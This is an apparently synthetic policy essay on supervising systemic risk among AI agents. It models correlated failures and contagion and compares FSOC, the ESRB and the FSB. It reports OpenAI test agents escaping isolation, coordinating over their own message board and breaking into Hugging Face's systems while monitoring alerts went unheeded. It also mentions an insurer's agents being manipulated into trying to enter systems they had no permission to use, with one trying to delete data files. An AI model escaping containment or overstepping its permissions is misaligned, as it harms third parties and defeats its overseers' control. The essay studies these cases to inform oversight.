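# Designing a supervisor for systemic risk among AI agents

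## Why AI agents might need supervision as a population

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems with little human direction. Its user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, which can include calling on other agents. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' unpredictability to this choice of means, because users cannot foresee everything an agent does on their behalf. Firms already use agents in customer service, payments, data handling and software deployment.

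Many agents run on an agent platform, a firm or service that hosts them or connects them to tools, data and each other. The agent ecosystem consists of all the agents that interact or share models, tools, platforms or counterparties, and the things they share. Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide so widely that a whole system stops performing its function.

The vocabulary for supervising such a risk comes from finance. Microprudential supervision aims to keep individual firms sound, for example by examining a bank's loans, reserves and controls. Macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole system stable, so its practitioners worry when every bank holds the same asset, even if each holds a prudent amount. A systemic supervisor is a public body with that wider responsibility. In finance, several bodies do at least part of this work, including the US Financial Stability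 Oversight Council, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the international Financial Stability Board. No public body appears to hold the full role for AI agents. The case for creating one depends on whether a population of agents can fail in ways that inspecting each agent, or each firm, would miss.

### How separate failures become one

Suppose that 1,000 firms each run one agent that pays invoices, and that each agent fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail on a normal day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than two days in a thousand. Staff at the affected firms can fix these failures by hand. Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model and that one shared fault causes every failure. Then no agent fails on 99% of days, but on the other three or four days a year all 1,000 fail and none of the firms' invoices get paid.

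Both cases average 10 failures a day, but their bad days differ greatly, as the table shows. The middle row covers a mixed case, in which a shared fault causes half of each agent's failures.

| Cause of the failures | Average per day | Usual day | Average over the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 10 | about 10 | about 19 |
| Half independent, half shared | 10 | about 5 | about 506 |
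| One shared fault | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

An examiner who visited each firm in turn would record the same 1% failure rate in all three cases. A larger population does not protect against a shared fault. If 100,000 agents fail independently, the worst 1% of days average about 1,080 failures, barely more than 1% of the fleet, but if they share one fault, the worst days still stop every agent. Real agents on a common model have different instructions, tools and tasks, so a fault in the model will often affect only some of them. Measurement is needed to find where they fall between the top and bottom rows.

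Failures can also spread between agents when one agent's faulty output becomes another's input and the second agent acts on it. How far they spread depends on the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If that number is one half, a single initial failure leads to an average of two in all (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). At 0.9, it leads to ten. At one or above, failures may spread through much of the population before they stop. Two populations of equally reliable agents can therefore behave very differently, depending on how their owners have connected them.

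If many agents rely on the same cloud host or data service, they all stop when it stops, even if none of them is faulty. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ordinary software, the faulty CrowdStrike security update that brought down millions of Windows devices worldwide. Each device needed manual repair. Having a second supplier protects against this kind of failure if customers can switch to it in time, but improving the agents does not.

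### What the theory derives and what it assumes

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives the most developed mathematical treatment. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, and they describe the monograph as preliminary and the views as their own. They start from the formula banks use for expected credit loss, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the exposure lost and the size of the exposure. For a single agent, they replace these terms with the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how far the action reaches.

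They then consider a fleet of agents running on one foundation model, the general-purpose model on which developers build many products. They measure expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst share of cases, which the last column of the table above also shows. They prove that when agents share a model, this loss has a minimum that adding more agents cannot reduce. They also derive a threshold for contagion and show that it depends on how the agents are linked.

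One of their results is that if agents rely more heavily on each other's outputs under stress, their behavior becomes correlated even when they share no model. Requiring a variety of models may therefore not solve the problem. Splitting up the technical connections between agents may not be enough either, because a compromised agent can influence others through the natural-language messages it sends them.

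The monograph's firmest policy conclusion is that monitoring cannot remove the worst part of the risk and that only prevention can, for instance by limiting shared dependence on a single model. That conclusion follows largely from Nagaraj and Lee's axiom that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. The axiom is plausible for some actions but false for others, such as a payment that a bank can hold for an hour. The theorem is most useful for sorting actions by whether a check can still catch them. Nagaraj and Lee chose the monograph's numbers for illustration and name calibration as the central open problem, so the numbers are not evidence about real deployments.

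*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) collects risks from existing literature and builds two scenarios, one in an electricity grid and one in social welfare. It focuses on emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and which nobody could deduce from the parts alone. In the grid scenario, trading agents herd and make prices swing, or arrive at collusive prices without any agreement, and agents develop communication that their designers did not plan. In the welfare scenario, the interaction of agents produces an implicit scoring of citizens. Such scenarios can show that a pattern is conceivable and suggest what to look for, but they can't show how often it happens.

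Cecchetti and colleagues wrote for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee and kept to finance. They list eleven current features of AI that can feed systemic risk, in order of importance. These are the first five:

- monitoring challenges: developers, users and authorities all struggle to understand what complex systems are doing
- concentration: thousands of companies use models that trace back to a very small number of providers
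- model uniformity: a flaw in a widely used model or data source can cause simultaneous failures
- overreliance: good results in good times lead people to trust AI in tasks where nobody has tested it
- speed: faster reactions amplify market swings and make a bad process harder to stop

In the committee's report, Cecchetti and colleagues assess all eleven features against five known sources of financial crises, such as common exposures and a lack of substitutes. Monitoring challenges contribute to all five sources, while concentration and model uniformity contribute to four each. These links are expert judgements, and Cecchetti and colleagues caution that the number of sources a feature contributes to doesn't show how strong its effect is. They call their list speculative and incomplete.

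They give a qualified "yes" to whether existing macroprudential tools can manage the risk. The scope of that answer is narrow, because the tools mostly restrict banks' balance sheets. They also note that the EU's macroprudential authorities have no power to regulate AI providers. Nagaraj and Lee give another reason why bank tools may not work for agents. Capital works in banking because losses and buffers are both money, so later income can make up for a loss. A bank with ample capital can absorb a trading loss that an agent caused, but no comparable reserve can undo a leak of records.

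### The Hugging Face incident as a supervisory case

The second mechanism, agents setting off other agents, occurred in practice in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the episode with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 communicating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

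The shared model also mattered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a single internal model and only about 5% to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also faced a common difficulty. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. It lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the causes. This resembles the influence through language that Nagaraj and Lee had modelled, though one case cannot provide the missing numbers.

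For a supervisor, it matters who knew what, and when. An internal OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test and the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July the company opened a security incident, but the leaders handling it did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July.

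Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that the company described the model behind the attack at that point as "still not known". OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

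For four days after the public disclosure, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not where the attack came from. OpenAI had weeks of warning signs but had not linked them to Hugging Face. Authority was also divided, with OpenAI able to stop the runs and Hugging Face able to close its own systems. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) mentions briefing its internal Safety and Security Committee but names no public authority with power over the tests, though this does not prove that none was involved.

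The outside review was independent, but OpenAI helped set its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the review and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt adds that the investigators were unpaid and that the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. A supervisor would ask about those two subjects first. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident, dated 30 September, ten weeks after the disclosure.

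A public supervisor might have caught the problem in June if the law had required OpenAI to report any loss of containment. But staff who did not think the alert serious enough to stop a test might not have reported it either. One company owned all the agents, so a firm-level rule that a test stops when agents break out of isolation could have prevented the attack without any new body. The incident was also not a systemic failure in the sense defined above. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own infrastructure and got into four accounts on four other services, but OpenAI reported no evidence of wider damage at those four, and no effect on its own customers' data or on the availability of its products. The incident is good evidence that agents can fail collectively, but much weaker evidence for a supervisor that watches across firms.

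### Whether liability and firm-level rules are enough

The alternative to a new supervisor is to make better use of existing law. If a faulty model causes losses at 1,000 firms and all of them can sue its developer, the developer has a strong reason to test the model. Regulators can also require each firm to keep a fallback supplier and a way to shut its agents down. If such rules work, a systemic supervisor would add cost with little benefit.

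Reed and colleagues explain why liability may work less well than this suggests. Legal responsibility for a tool or a human agent usually depends on what its user could foresee and what precautions the user took, but autonomous systems are harder to foresee and control. Knowledge is also scattered along the supply chain: the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the user knows how it will be used, but neither knows both, and some risks arise only from the combination. Reed and colleagues would still hold the regulated user mainly responsible, and would assign further duties according to each actor's knowledge and control. Microsoft, itself a supplier of AI, funded the work, although this conclusion would bring more of the supply chain under regulation. The argument supports better firm-level rules but does not by itself justify a supervisor for the agent population as a whole.

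The stronger argument concerns losses that nobody in the chain has to bear. A firm that prevents failures in its own agents also protects everyone connected to them, but gains nothing from that protection. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms therefore spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with a firm's reach through the system. Liability could in principle close the gap, but only up to what the firm can pay. Cecchetti and colleagues make the same point about limited companies in finance, whose owners cannot lose more than they invested and so take more risk than is good for society.

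Records of failures across firms would do much to settle the matter. If the 1,000 invoice agents failed independently, the number of failures each day would vary around the average of 10 with a standard deviation of about 3. If any two agents' failures had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation would rise to about 10. (The variance is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the number of agents, *p* the daily failure rate and *ρ* the correlation.) Someone with dated records from all 1,000 firms, including the model and supplier for each failure, could detect a correlation that small, which a firm with one agent could never do.

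If such records showed little clustering of failures, or showed that firms switch suppliers within hours when one fails, the sceptics would have the better case. Failures that repeatedly clustered by model or supplier, with losses larger than the responsible firm could pay, would be strong evidence for a systemic supervisor.

Some of the data needed to measure how agent incidents correlate across companies may already exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more agent incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the companies' findings. But if each company keeps its own logs, nobody can measure the correlation until someone has the right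 to combine them.

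## How FSOC, the ESRB and the FSB are built and how they act

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banking, securities and insurance regulators each supervised firms in their own sector, and neither the United States nor the European Union had a public body responsible for assessing risk across the whole financial system. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010. These bodies study the financial system, agree on findings and ask those with binding powers to act on them. They do not write the rules that banks or funds must follow.

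FSOC and the ESRB rely on comply or explain, which requires the recipient of a recommendation to follow it or give reasons for not doing so. The FSB cannot impose even that duty and depends on persuasion. How well either approach would work for AI agents depends largely on who receives the recommendation and what they have the power to do.

### The US Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act. Its ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it; the heads of eight federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); and an insurance expert whom the President appoints. Its five nonvoting members are three state regulators and the directors of the Federal Insurance Office and the Office of Financial Research, which supplies data and analysis. A small secretariat works inside the Treasury. Most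 decisions need a majority of the voting members in office, but designating a company for closer supervision takes two-thirds, including the Treasury Secretary.

Section 120 of the Act gives the Council its comply-or-explain power, which works as follows:

1. The Council determines that a financial activity could spread serious problems among companies or markets, for example because of its scale, concentration or interconnectedness.
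2. It consults the agencies that regulate the activity and asks the public to comment on a proposed recommendation.
3. It issues a final recommendation, which can ask an agency to restrict the activity or even prohibit it.
4. The agency must impose the recommended standard or a similar one that the Council accepts. If it decides against doing so, it has 90 days to explain why in writing.
5. The Council reports to Congress on the recommendation and on what the agency did about it.

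The Council came closest to using the whole procedure with money market funds. These funds hold short-term debt and traditionally let investors withdraw at a fixed price of $1 a share. A fund whose assets are worth 99.6 cents a share can round up to $1. But if half its investors leave at that price, the remaining shares are worth only 99.2 cents, too little to round up, so each investor has a reason to leave before the others. In September 2008, losses at one fund set off a run on many others, and the Treasury had to guarantee them.

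In August 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a reform because three of the SEC's five commissioners would not support it. The Council then took up the issue and published three options for comment in November. Funds could let their share price float, hold a small loss buffer and delay part of large withdrawals, or hold a 3% buffer alongside other safeguards. The SEC proposed its own rule in June 2013 and adopted it in July 2014. The rule required a floating price for some funds that serve institutions and allowed many funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals under stress.

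The Council never issued a final recommendation, so the 90-day period never began. It seems to have prompted the SEC to act by making clear that it might issue one, though the SEC had been working on reform before the Council stepped in and might have returned to it anyway. The new rule did not prevent another run on institutional funds in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve set up an emergency lending programme to support them. In 2023 the SEC removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals, partly because investors had rushed to withdraw before funds could use it.

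The Council has so far held discussions on AI. Its annual report for 2023 named AI as a vulnerability in the financial system. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a series of roundtables, which the US Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* describes as a joint project with the department's AI Transformation Office. They bring together financial institutions, technology firms, regulators and specialists to identify the most valuable uses of AI and practical ways to expand them while preserving safety and soundness. The topics include financial stability, strategy, value generation and cybersecurity. The first roundtable, on 4 March 2026, covered strategy and governance principles. The roundtables can help regulators learn what banks are doing, but they don't oblige any agency to respond.

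Section 120 could support a recommendation on how banks use AI agents, because that is a practice of financial companies. It would not cover a developer that sells the same model to hospitals and software firms. If a risky activity takes place at a nonbank financial company with no primary regulator, the Act directs the Council to recommend legislation to Congress, which would then have to pass it to close the gap in the law.

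### The European Systemic Risk Board

The EU set up the ESRB through Regulation 1092/2010. The President of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs it, and the ECB provides its secretariat in Frankfurt. Central banks hold most of the votes on its decision-making body, the General Board. The ECB's President and Vice-President and the governors of the 27 national central banks have 29 votes. Other members have fewer than a dozen, and they include a European Commissioner, the chairs of the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities, and the heads of the ESRB's advisory committees. National supervisors attend without a vote.

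The ESRB can issue a warning, which describes a risk, by simple majority. A recommendation, which also proposes a remedy and a timetable, requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Publishing either one also takes a two-thirds vote, and the ESRB must first give the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, enough notice to react. The ESRB can therefore warn a government privately and keep the option of publishing later. Caution about publishing makes sense in finance, because a public warning about a weak bank could start a run on it. A public warning about an unpatched flaw in a widely used AI agent could similarly make the problem worse by helping attackers.

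The ESRB can address recommendations to the EU as a whole, member states, and European or national authorities. Under "act or explain", its version of comply or explain, recipients must tell the ESRB and the Council of the EU what they have done, or justify doing nothing. ESRB assessors then grade the response from fully compliant to non-compliant, and judge separately whether the recipient has adequately explained any inaction. If the response is inadequate, the ESRB informs the recipient and the Council. It cannot fine anyone or write the missing rule itself.

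The ESRB's work on housing shows how long it can take to move from a warning to a recommendation. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks from household debt and house prices. In 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Austria, another of the eight, had introduced voluntary guidance for banks in 2018, but many new loans still didn't meet it. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended that Austria adopt binding limits.

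Austria's financial regulator introduced binding limits on home loans in August 2022, nearly six years after the ESRB's warning. Until they expired in June 2025, the limits capped a loan at 90% of the property's value, repayments at 40% of the borrower's net income and the term at 35 years, with some exemptions. Introducing them was quick compared with the earlier steps, once the regulator decided to use a power that the ESRB lacked.

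The ESRB can move faster when its members agree. In May 2020, a few months into the pandemic, it recommended that authorities ask banks, insurers and some other firms not to pay dividends until at least January 2021. Supervisors already had regular contact with those firms and could press them directly.

In a crisis the ESRB can also send the Council of the EU a confidential warning and an assessment of the situation. The ESRB, the Commission and the three EU financial authorities can each ask the Council to declare an emergency. Only the Council can declare one, and doing so lets the three authorities require national regulators to take specific action.

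For AI, the list of bodies that can receive ESRB recommendations matters more than the voting rule. The EU's macroprudential authorities, as Cecchetti and colleagues noted, cannot regulate AI providers. But the ESRB can address recommendations, including on changes to EU law, to the Commission, which supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. An ESRB finding about a shared model could therefore reach a body with power over its developer. The ESRB would have to show that the model threatened the financial system, because that is what its mandate covers.

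### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB has the widest reach of the three but the weakest legal position. The G20, a group of major economies, created it at the 2009 London summit. According to the FSB (2026), its members are the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, groupings of regulators and committees of central bank experts. It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, chairs it, and the Bank for International Settlements hosts its secretariat in Basel.

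FSB members decide by consensus, so a determined objector can delay a decision or weaken its wording. Under the FSB's charter, its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. But members commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing peer review, in which experts from other members examine one country's system or compare how several countries handle one subject. The FSB publishes the results and reports to the G20, whose finance ministers can press each other to implement the standards.

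That pressure has limits. In October 2025 an interim review by the FSB (2025), led by its former chair Randal Quarles, found that countries had not fully, promptly or consistently carried out the G20's financial reforms. In the summary of *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that month, Bailey (2025) said that the FSB would shift its focus from developing policy to monitoring and supporting the implementation of reforms that members had already agreed. If governments are slow to implement reforms they have endorsed at summits, banks may be even slower to adopt practices that the FSB describes as a menu.

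### From an AI warning to twelve practices

The FSB's current work on AI began with an assessment in November 2024 that updated a report from 2017. Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of the FSB's announcement, lists four vulnerabilities that could increase systemic risk:

- dependence on outside suppliers, and concentration among them
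- correlated behaviour in markets
- cyber risk
- weaknesses in models, data and their governance

The assessment found that existing rules dealt with many of these vulnerabilities but that authorities had too little data on who was using AI and how. It recommended that the FSB, international standard-setters and national authorities consider how to fill that gap and check whether their policies were adequate.

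According to the blogger elmerdata, in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, a second report in October 2025 covered indicators of AI adoption, how critical each outside AI service is, how easily a firm could replace it, and how concentrated the use of popular models has become. The report also acknowledged that authorities' monitoring was at an early stage. A supervisor would need such indicators to detect the shared failures described earlier.

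The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft released for comment on 10 June, set out 12 practices for financial institutions. The first four cover the whole organisation, including board oversight, clear responsibility for AI, records of its use and the ability to adapt. The next six cover each use of AI, including assessing its risks, choosing a model, managing data, explaining results, testing performance and keeping human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. The practices apply in proportion to a firm's size, complexity and role in the financial system, and to the AI's importance to its work.

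The FSB did not present the 12 practices as an international standard. It also said it had not designed them for the recent risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models, although some of them would help. In its consultation, the FSB asked whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents.

The FSB (2026) published more than 120 responses after comments closed on 22 July. They came from large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and UBS, small US banks, insurers, payment companies, AI start-ups, individuals and a few public authorities, including the Bank of Russia and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The consultation was about banks' dependence on the companies whose models they share, but none of the largest AI developers or cloud providers appears on the list under its own name. Some may have replied through a trade association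 such as techUK or asked the FSB not to publish their comments.

Industry groups wanted the practices to stay voluntary. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the risks but asked that neither the practices nor the case studies become prescriptive requirements. Its concern was realistic, because an examiner can give a voluntary practice some force by asking a bank why it has not adopted it. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), written for financial clients, the law firm Skadden expected the practices to influence supervisors and advised firms to compare their own governance with them.

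While the FSB was revising the draft, its chair, Bailey, raised a broader concern in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* dates the letter to 28 August. In the letter's summary, Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber attacks and undermine confidence across the financial system. He linked that danger to many firms' dependence on a small number of technology suppliers. Phoebe Seers, reporting for Reuters, adds that Bailey saw many countries as lacking systems to manage the deployment of advanced models. He asked authorities to support the safe release of such models and, according to an FSB press release (2026), asked financial institutions to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from disruption.

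In his letter, Bailey announced no rule, data collection or stress test, as elmerdata points out, and did not identify AI agents as a systemic risk in themselves. Elmerdata also separates two dangers of relying on the same few suppliers: firms that use similar models may make the same bad decision, or an attacker may find one weakness that works against all of them. The letter was about the second danger. The FSB's 2024 assessment had already listed correlated market behaviour, which is closer to the first.

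Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 12 October, ahead of a meeting in Bangkok. EFE's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* reports that he presented the finished AI report and promised that safe AI adoption would be prominent in the FSB's work the following year. The FSB published the report on 15 October, 127 days after the draft and almost two years after the 2024 assessment.

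The final text is firmer on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and that it says firms should define, according to risk, when an agent must stop and ask for human approval. The FSB dropped a suggestion that institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's actions can change when it gets new tools or prompts. This suggests that a firm should not rely on a single test before deployment.

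A case study in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer whose testers found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Rules on when an agent needs approval could limit such damage at that insurer, but a supervisor would not learn from them how many other insurers ran agents with the same weakness.

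The twelfth practice, on outside suppliers, has the same limitation. It asks each institution to consider how concentrated its supply chain is and how it would keep operating if a supplier failed. Suppose 200 banks that share a supplier all do this well and choose the same backup. Each plan is sensible, but if the supplier fails, all 200 banks will turn to the backup at once, and it may not have enough capacity. Someone would have to compare the plans to notice this. The FSB diagnosed a risk to the whole system in 2024 and again in August 2026, but most of the practices it published in October are for firms to apply individually.

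### Which steps could work for AI agents

The table compares how the three bodies normally act. The row for FSOC describes section 120 and leaves out its power to designate companies.

| Body | Members | Vote | Addressee | Force | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSOC | 10 with a vote, mostly heads of federal agencies, and 5 without | Majority of voting members in office | Financial regulators | Adopt the standard or an accepted alternative, or explain within 90 days | Report to Congress |
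| ESRB | Mostly central banks, with the Commission, EU financial authorities and advisers | Simple majority for a warning; two-thirds for a recommendation or to publish | The EU, member states, and European and national authorities | Act or explain, for recommendations | Notice to the Council of the EU, and possible publicity |
| FSB | Authorities from 24 jurisdictions, and international bodies | Consensus | Member authorities, standard-setters and, for the AI practices, financial institutions | None in law | Peer review, publication and pressure through the G20 |

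Suppose records from the 1,000 firms with invoice-paying agents showed that the agents failed together whenever one popular model failed. FSOC could recommend that bank regulators limit how far banks rely on that model. The regulators could make this limit binding, but only on the banks among the 1,000 firms. The ESRB could make a similar recommendation to European authorities or ask the Commission to change the law. The FSB could encourage financial institutions everywhere to keep a second supplier. A manufacturer whose invoices had gone unpaid would benefit little from any of this, and none of the three bodies could order the developer to fix the model.

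The procedures would transfer fairly easily to a supervisor for AI agents. It could publish its reasoning, invite comment, set a deadline for a reply and grade the response. It could also hold a separate vote on publication, as the ESRB does, which would give a developer time to repair a dangerous flaw before attackers learned of it. International peer review could compare how countries handle agent failures even if their laws differ. These procedures require a mandate and competent staff, but little power to give orders.

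The step from recommendation to action would be much harder to copy. The SEC could rewrite the rules for money market funds because Congress had already given it authority over them, and Austria's regulator could cap home loans for a similar reason. A council of agencies with no authority over model developers or agent platforms could agree on a remedy, but no member could carry it out. Legislators would need to give that authority to at least one member, or to the supervisor itself, before comply or explain could work for AI agents as it does in finance.

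Slowness is another obstacle. In the Hugging Face case, the intrusion began about six weeks after OpenAI staff first noticed the agents' message board. Even if FSOC had issued a final recommendation on the day the staff noticed, the 90 days it allows for a reply would have ended after the intrusion began. These procedures suit risks that build up over months or years, such as growing dependence on a single model. For an incident already under way, a supervisor would need something closer to the ESRB's confidential warning, sent to an authority that can act the same day.

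Legislators could also apply a "comply or explain" rule to companies. A developer or agent platform would then have to answer a supervisor's recommendation by a fixed date, even if the supervisor could not compel it to follow the recommendation. None of the three bodies' founding texts puts that duty on a private company. In a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw the alert and advised that the test could continue, the duty would have forced the company to document its decision. The supervisor would still need access to the company's logs to judge whether the explanation was true.

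## Writing a stability mandate for AI agents

A statutory mandate is the part of a law that sets a public body's goal. It also limits what the body may do, since a firm can ask a court to strike down an order that does not serve that goal. Legislators can use the mandate to judge the body's work. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), people saw the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) as a way to make regulators consider risks beyond their usual remit. AI agents raise the same problem. A banking regulator might notice that hundreds of banks run agents on one model, but if its mandate is to keep each bank sound, it may have no authority to act.

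A mandate's wording can also rule out measures that would help. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the organisation that writes reliability standards for the US grid cannot order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line, even if that would make blackouts less likely.

### How five laws describe the danger

A drafter could borrow from at least five laws. Section 112 of the Dodd-Frank Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Council authority*, lists FSOC's purposes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) sets out the ESRB's mission. The EU's AI Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, defines systemic risk for general-purpose AI models. The Digital Services Act (DSA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), uses the same term for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million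 monthly users in the EU. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act defines the "reliable operation" of the grid.

| Law | What it protects | Source of the danger | How serious it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 112 | The US financial system | Distress, failure or ongoing activities of large financial companies, or events outside finance | No level given |
| ESRB Regulation, Articles 2 and 3 | The EU financial system and the economy around it | Disruption in the financial system | Potential for "serious negative consequences" |
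| AI Act, Article 3(65) | The EU market, health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society | The "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models | A "significant impact" that can spread "at scale across the value chain" |
| DSA, Article 34 | Fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and more | The design, functioning or use of a very large platform or search engine | No general minimum |
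| Federal Power Act, section 215 | The interconnected grid | A sudden disturbance or an unexpected failure of a component | "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures" |

FSOC's purposes include identifying risks that arise outside financial markets, so the Council could study an AI developer even though it could not send the developer a recommendation. It is also meant to end investors' expectation that the government will rescue large companies. This goal would matter for AI too if so many firms depended on one developer that governments felt obliged to save it.

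The ESRB's definition of systemic risk requires a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. A market fall that hurt only traders would not qualify. For AI agents, a similar test would separate an outage that inconveniences software firms from one that stops people getting their medicines.

Only the electricity law mentions cascading failures. It also defines an "Interconnection" as an area where equipment runs in step, so that a failure in one part can stop operators elsewhere from running their own parts reliably. An agent ecosystem is similar. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) distinguishes reliable operation, which means withstanding sudden disturbances, from having enough electricity to meet demand. A drafter could similarly leave a general shortage of computing power outside an agent supervisor's mandate. But copying the word "sudden"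 would be a mistake, because dependence on one model can build up over years.

### Whether the AI Act's definition is too narrow

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is narrow and ambiguous. They point out that research on systemic risk in finance looks at how the parts of a system interact, while the Act starts from what a single model can do. The Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

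Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read "specific to". It could mean that the category of risk exists only in the most advanced models, which could exclude many risks, such as cyber attacks and disinformation, because older models pose them too. It could mean that the risk is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Or it could mean only that the risk comes from capabilities those models have, even if older models have them too. They would prefer the third reading, which is the broadest, but conclude that the second prevails, partly because it fits the European Commission's guidelines. Under the second reading, a danger that is equally high in old and new models is not systemic, however severe it is.

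They object that older models also do widespread harm, citing image models that people use to make fake nude pictures. A model can also lose its systemic status when a rival releases a better one, even if just as many firms still depend on it. They also object to requiring a significant impact on the "Union market". They propose reading "market" broadly enough to include fundamental rights, and eventually deleting the phrase. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the amending law, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the definition.

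Harm that arises from the interaction of several compliant models is a hard test for this definition. Suppose hospitals' purchasing agents order a drug early when its price rises, and wholesalers' pricing agents raise the price when orders rise. If every 100 early orders raise the price enough to trigger another 120, the tenth round of orders will be about five times the size of the first. Wholesalers run out of the drug, and some patients go without it. The agents run on four models from four developers, all of whom followed the law, and each agent did what its owner asked.

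This shortage would significantly affect the market but would probably not count as a systemic risk under the Act. Older models could create the same loop, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues also take "across the value chain" to mean downwards, from a model to the products built on it, whereas this harm passes sideways between customers of different developers. The Act does mention interaction between AI systems in its definition of foreseeable misuse, but nobody misused these agents.

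The definition would cover some interactions between agents. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents used their own message board to coordinate an attack, which less capable models might not have managed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists cyber offence and loss of control among its four specified systemic risks. But the incident began in a company's internal test, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A stability mandate with the same exclusion could miss similar incidents.

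Hacker and colleagues propose judging systemic risk by four criteria: its scale, whether it causes collective harm, whether that harm is reversible, and how it spreads through a complex system. They explicitly include failures across several models and many autonomous agents, so the drug shortage would qualify. They also classify large-scale discrimination, false information from AI models and AI's environmental damage as systemic. Each may deserve regulation, but a mandate that wide would have few clear limits, and the supervisor would duplicate the work of several existing authorities.

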